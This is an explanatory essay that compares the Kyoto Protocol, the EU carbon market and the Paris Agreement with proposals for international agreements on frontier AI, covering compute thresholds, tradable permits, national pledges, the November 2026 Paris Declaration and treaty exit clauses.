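The proposals in the review set the threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include the computation used to improve a model afterwards and to run it.

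Governments would have to keep lowering any compute threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would take a quarter of that in two years and fall below a threshold set at today's level. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite want the threshold reviewed every couple of months. Kyoto's budgets stayed fixed for five years, and governments took longer than that to bring a new set into force. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore let the safety institutes revise the threshold.

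Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which appeared at the World Economic Forum in February 2026, makes a proposal closer to Kyoto's budgets, although it is modeled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits, which they could trade. Riskier runs would require more permits. For a run using 100 units of compute, for instance, a developer with strong safeguards might need 80 permits and a careless one 150, so spending on safety would save money. Auctioning the permits could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

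Christoph points to the EU market's record. It began in 2005 with too many permits, and the price crashed, but regulators tightened the cap and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. However, the EU market is easier to enforce than Kyoto was, because companies that run short of permits pay fines and answer to national authorities and courts. A worldwide market in compute would have to work between governments, and Kyoto's only comparable penalty for governments was the deduction that Canada avoided by leaving.

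Trading also suits carbon better than compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so it doesn't matter to the climate who holds the permits. With AI, the danger may come from one very large training run. The richest developer could buy permits from many small ones and train a larger model while total compute stayed under the cap. A generous first allocation would make this worse, since states could sell their surplus permits to the leaders, much as Kyoto's members could buy hot air. The risk multiplier might counter this if it rose steeply with the size of the run.

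Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work to stay below a threshold. He sees permits as one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations and incident reports.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Tonnes of carbon dioxide measure a country's contribution to climate change fairly directly, but compute is only a rough guide to what an AI model can do, and it doesn't show how well the developer has secured the model. Scholefield and colleagues therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that need testing. But the tests are still immature. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

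Kyoto's penalty also depended on states being able to make up for excess emissions. A state that emitted 10 tonnes too many could emit 13 fewer later, leaving the atmosphere roughly as it would have been. A state may not be able to make up for a dangerous AI system in this way. Once a model is trained, its developer can copy the files at almost no cost, and so can anyone who steals them. If a state exceeded its compute allowance by 10 units, deducting 13 from its next allowance would not remove the model or undo any harm it had already done. An AI treaty would need checks before and during a training run, whereas Kyoto's final accounts were ready three years after the period they covered.

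Perlo himself names two further differences. The dispute over China's status as a developing country never involved a national security rivalry like the current one over AI, and climate politics has no equivalent to the concentration of advanced computing power in a few countries. A state that secretly broke an AI limit might gain a military advantage, so its rival would have to plan for that possibility.

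This is largely why Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, they argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and that it currently prefers not to regulate at all. They also argue that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.

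Chatham House expects rapid progress only after a crisis, as with nuclear safety after Chernobyl and bank regulation after 2008. It advises governments to prepare by writing "off-the-shelf" treaty texts with agreed red lines. Perlo also advises having a draft ready, but he hopes summits can begin binding talks without a disaster. The Senate vote supports Chatham House's more pessimistic view, since Kyoto's negotiators had a text and a deadline and still could not bring in the largest emitter. A draft could still save time after a crisis, provided it does not fix the wrong exemptions in advance.

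### A deal between a few states

The concentration of AI development, which Perlo lists as a difference from climate change, could also make a binding deal easier. The Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55 parties to enter into force, whereas a limit on AI might start with the United States and China. According to some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, a treaty between two states is more feasible in the short term than one open to all.

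Having fewer states also weakens the incentive to free ride. In the earlier example of ten states, a cut cost 5 and was worth 10 in total, but the state that made it received only 1. If two states shared the same 10 equally, each would receive 5 from its own restraint, just enough to cover the cost. This leaves out the value of a lead over the other state, which could easily outweigh the other costs and benefits.

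Computing power is also easier to police than the list of differences suggests. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres show up on satellite and infrared images and use a lot of electricity. The chip supply chain is concentrated, so governments can require sellers to report where chips go and can cut off buyers who break the rules. These controls might also limit leakage, because a developer who moved abroad to avoid the treaty would still need chips.

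Other states would be easier to bring into an AI treaty once the United States and China had both joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. He suggests trade restrictions as one way to enforce participation, but warns that strong restrictions may not be credible. Under one AI proposal, certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, few other countries could afford to stay out, but the threat of restrictions would be much less credible against either of those two.

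China's objection to inspections would be weaker against a plain limit on compute than against the conditional treaty. The treaty's auditors would need access to the inner workings of models, whereas counting chips and data centres would reveal far less. But a satellite image cannot show whether a data centre is training one enormous model or answering millions of customers, so inspectors would need the operator's records or a site visit to find out.

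## National pledges under review: the Paris Agreement and its AI versions

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's negotiated limits with targets that each state sets for itself. Three recent calls for an AI treaty use it as their model, largely because almost every state joined it.

### The five-year cycle

A state that joins the Paris Agreement must submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renew it every five years. The state decides how much to cut its emissions and how. Others then review its progress but cannot penalise it. This approach is known as pledge and review.

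The current round began in 2023 with the first global stocktake, in which governments assessed their combined progress and concluded that they were not yet on track. Each state then had to submit a new NDC by February 2025 that took the stocktake into account and went further than its last one. It also had to explain why it considered the plan fair and ambitious. Every two years states report their emissions and progress under common rules, and outside experts check the reports. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026, the next stocktake in 2028 and the next NDCs in 2030.

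States must submit a plan. They must also intend to achieve it and take measures at home towards it, but nothing in the agreement explicitly obliges them to succeed, according to Columbia Law School's *International Law's Administrative Law Turn and the Paris Agreement* (2025). The stocktake covers the world as a whole, so it doesn't identify the states that did too little. A compliance committee follows up on missing plans, but it can only ask for reasons and offer help. Twelve countries had ignored its repeated questions by July 2026, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026).

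### What the pledges have achieved

Most states eventually submit a plan. UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers* reports that the UN climate secretariat had received only 64 new NDCs seven months after the February 2025 deadline. By 9 November 2026 it had received 163, from a membership of 194, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from COP31.

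The plans fall far short of what the agreement's temperature goals require. The UN Environment Programme compares the two every year in its Emissions Gap Report. According to the latest edition, from October, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% lower than in 2025 if states carried out their plans in full, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Even the most favourable route back to 1.5°C, on which warming first peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, requires a cut of 45%. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that a separate UN synthesis of the 154 plans received by August projects a smaller cut of 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also meet their conditional targets.

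The latest Emissions Gap Report projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if states keep their pledges and 2.8°C on the current path (Borenstein, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate*, 2026). A year earlier, the projection if states kept their pledges was 2.3–2.5°C (PBL, *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, 2025). The latest report attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions.

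Defenders of the process point to how much worse the outlook used to be. Lee (2025), in *The UN climate process remains indispensable*, puts the expected warming before Paris at 4–5°C. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, credits international cooperation with the improvement. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway because renewable power became cheap, although national pledges may have sped up the fall in price by creating demand. But Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years. Its projection based on states' 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C, even though the latest round of NDCs was supposed to be more ambitious than the last.

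A laboratory experiment points to the same weakness. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of players propose a collective target, announce individual pledges and then decide how much money to contribute to avoid a loss for the whole group. When players could review one another, they set higher targets and pledged more, but they contributed little more. This suggests that ambitious pledges are poor evidence of what states will do, although a real pledge may be harder to abandon than one in a game, because governments answer to voters and courts and deal with each other for decades.

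### The American exits

The United States first left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, as 21st Century Chronicle reports, and rejoined on 19 February 2021. It gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and its second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) specified. It is now also leaving the UNFCCC. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

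The United States remains a member of the UNFCCC until February. After that, a future government would have to rejoin the convention before it could rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to members of the convention (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)).

These exits weaken one of the main arguments for pledges. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that Kyoto's strict targets discouraged the United States and others from taking part, and that letting states set their own targets brought more of them into Paris. That freedom helped bring in China and India, which had no limits under Kyoto. But the United States left Paris even though it could have stayed and submitted a much weaker plan without legal penalty. The Trump administration complained that such agreements "do not reflect our country's values",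 and a looser target would not have resolved that complaint.

Lee replies that the negotiations have survived without the United States before, and that the EU, China, India and others now share leadership. So far no other state has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

### What the International Court of Justice said

In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, interpreted the duties attached to NDCs more strictly than many governments had. It said that each NDC must be more demanding than the last, reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. The state must then pursue measures that are reasonably capable of achieving its NDC. These are duties of effort, so a state that tries seriously and still misses its target has not broken them.

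The court also found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires equivalent conduct from states outside the agreement. Columbia Law School concludes that leaving the agreement would make little sense. The opinion is not binding, though, and seven months after the court delivered it, the United States gave notice that it would leave the UNFCCC. The opinion may matter more in national courts, where campaigners can use it to challenge weak plans.

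An AI agreement could not count on the same support. The court could draw on an established duty to prevent environmental harm, but no court has yet recognised a comparable duty for frontier AI. If governments want AI pledges to carry a duty of serious effort, they should write that duty into the agreement.

### Three calls for an AI Paris Agreement

The Harvard International Review essay takes the least from the Paris Agreement. It favours the wide membership and the freedom to set targets, but acknowledges that states can pledge too little, or promise something infeasible, because they expect no consequences. They may also avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The essay doesn't design a treaty, and it notes that most experts who compare climate and AI would rather create a body like the IPCC. It supports a broad AI agreement mostly as a symbol that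 rival powers can still cooperate.

*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, an abstract from the National University of Singapore's law faculty, borrows more of the structure. It argues that imposing goals on states does not increase participation, while complete freedom to choose goals does not produce results. It proposes a hybrid of voluntary commitments, shared global goals and accountability among peers, which differs from Villalobos and Maas's hybrid. States would phase the agreement in, with technical help and allowances for developing countries, and different domains of AI would have separate layers of rules.

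Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes the most demanding version in an article in Pearls and Irritations. She takes voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation from Paris, and adds testing, limits and verification from nuclear non-proliferation because she thinks political trust between the United States and China is too weak to rely on. She also wants duties for companies and political bodies that can impose consequences when a state ignores its commitments, neither of which Paris has. Her mandatory incident reports and independent tests would leave states much less freedom than an NDC does, so states that joined Paris because it required little might not join an agreement like hers.

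### What an AI pledge could contain

Palacio's list of topics is a reasonable starting point for a national AI pledge. A state might promise, for instance, that from 2028 every model trained on its territory above a compute threshold will pass an independent safety test before release. It could also promise that developers will report serious incidents to a national authority within three days and meet a named security standard for protecting model weights. Every two years it would report how many models crossed the threshold, how many were tested and what went wrong.

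National AI safety institutes could review the technical part by repeating a sample of each other's tests. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could write the collective stocktake, and a conference of member states could discuss it and ask for stronger pledges. This division follows Palacio's distinction between technical and political bodies. The reviewers would need access to models that companies and governments want to keep secret, whereas outsiders can estimate much of a country's carbon emissions from its fuel use.

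Adding up AI pledges would be harder still. Scientists can convert climate pledges into tonnes of emissions and compare the total with what a temperature goal requires. Promises to test models and to report incidents have no common unit, and governments have not agreed on a target level of AI risk. A stocktake could instead track the share of frontier models that had an outside test before release, but even a 95% share would not be reassuring if the most dangerous model was among the other 5%.

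### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on frontier AI. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The full text, given in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), has little in common with the Paris Agreement.

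| | Paris Agreement | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 194 parties | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Commitments | Each state writes its own plan | One general text for all signatories |
| Timetable | New plan every five years | None |
| Reporting | Every two years, under common rules | Non-sensitive test results in a standard format, with no dates |
| Review | Expert checks and a collective stocktake | Outside evaluation of models, but no review of the signatories |
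| Getting stricter | Each plan must go beyond the last | No such rule |

The declaration contains promises and some reporting, but no individual national pledges and no way to check whether the signatories keep their word. Many of the promises are hedged. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help".

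The developers made a firmer commitment to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. For AI, having companies sign alongside governments also improves on the climate treaties, since companies build most frontier models. Lee recommends something similar for climate, where national plans remain abstract until they affect corporate investment.

The governments could turn the declaration into a pledge system fairly easily. Each signatory would publish its own plan, with dates, and the group would meet every year to compare results. But this would not bring in those that did not sign, including the United States, China, Google and all Chinese developers.

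### When one developer stays out

Whether an agreement without some of the leaders helps depends on what those leaders do next. As an invented example, suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%.

| Case | Risk from each of four developers | Risk from the fifth | Total risk |
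|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| All five join | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Four join, the fifth carries on as before | 0.2% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Four join, the fifth races ahead | 0.2% | 10% | 10.7% |

If the fifth developer carries on as before, the partial agreement cuts the risk to everyone, including that developer, from 9.6% to 2.8%. The fifth developer can therefore free ride, benefiting from the agreement without slowing its work or spending more on safety. Joining would require it to do both, and would lower the risk only to 1.0%.

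The last row shows leakage. The fifth developer might attract customers and researchers who dislike the new rules, or it might take fewer precautions because it sees a chance to overtake the others. If its risk rises above about 8.9%, the world is worse off than with no agreement. Leakage under Kyoto offset emissions cuts made elsewhere, but a single reckless AI developer could do far more harm than the other four had prevented.

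Its rivals' restraint might instead let the fifth developer slow down, if it was rushing mainly because it feared them. The figures also assume that each developer's risk is independent, which is doubtful if developers use similar methods and share the same flaws. Still, most of the effort behind an AI agreement should go toward the developer most likely to race, even if that means signing up far fewer countries that have no frontier developers.

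Supporters of pledges can reply that an incomplete agreement is a first step, because states that exchange reports learn to trust one another's figures and build the offices and methods that binding rules would need. The climate treaties offer some support for this. States began reporting their emissions under the 1992 convention before they negotiated Kyoto's budgets, which would have been hard to set without the data. But eleven years after Paris, governments have not returned to binding limits, and many still submit their plans late. Shared test results and incident reports would be useful for AI in any case, but they do not make a binding treaty likely.

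### Exit clauses

Paris allows a state that has been a member for three years to leave at any time, on one year's notice and without giving a reason. An AI agreement would need rules for individual exits too, but it would also need to specify when to loosen its restrictions for everyone, because lasting limits could mean giving up large benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including Paris, and found that none specified when the treaty would have achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly dealt with a single state that wanted to leave early.

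Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed on a cap on training compute, which is closer to Kyoto than to Paris. He compares several ways to decide when to raise the cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Waiting until experts find that safety research has advanced far enough would track the real risk better, but governments might not accept the experts' judgement. If the rule depends on the absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident.

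The paper recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The idea of settling details later comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but here the restrictions would apply from the start, and members would leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

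A member could also leave on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. With Paris's one-year notice, an outsider could build one and start training while the members were still bound by the cap. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

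The cap lapses after five years unless members agree to extend it, so a member that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase could require the consent of only a chosen group of members. That would make it harder for one state to block the conditions, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to the group.
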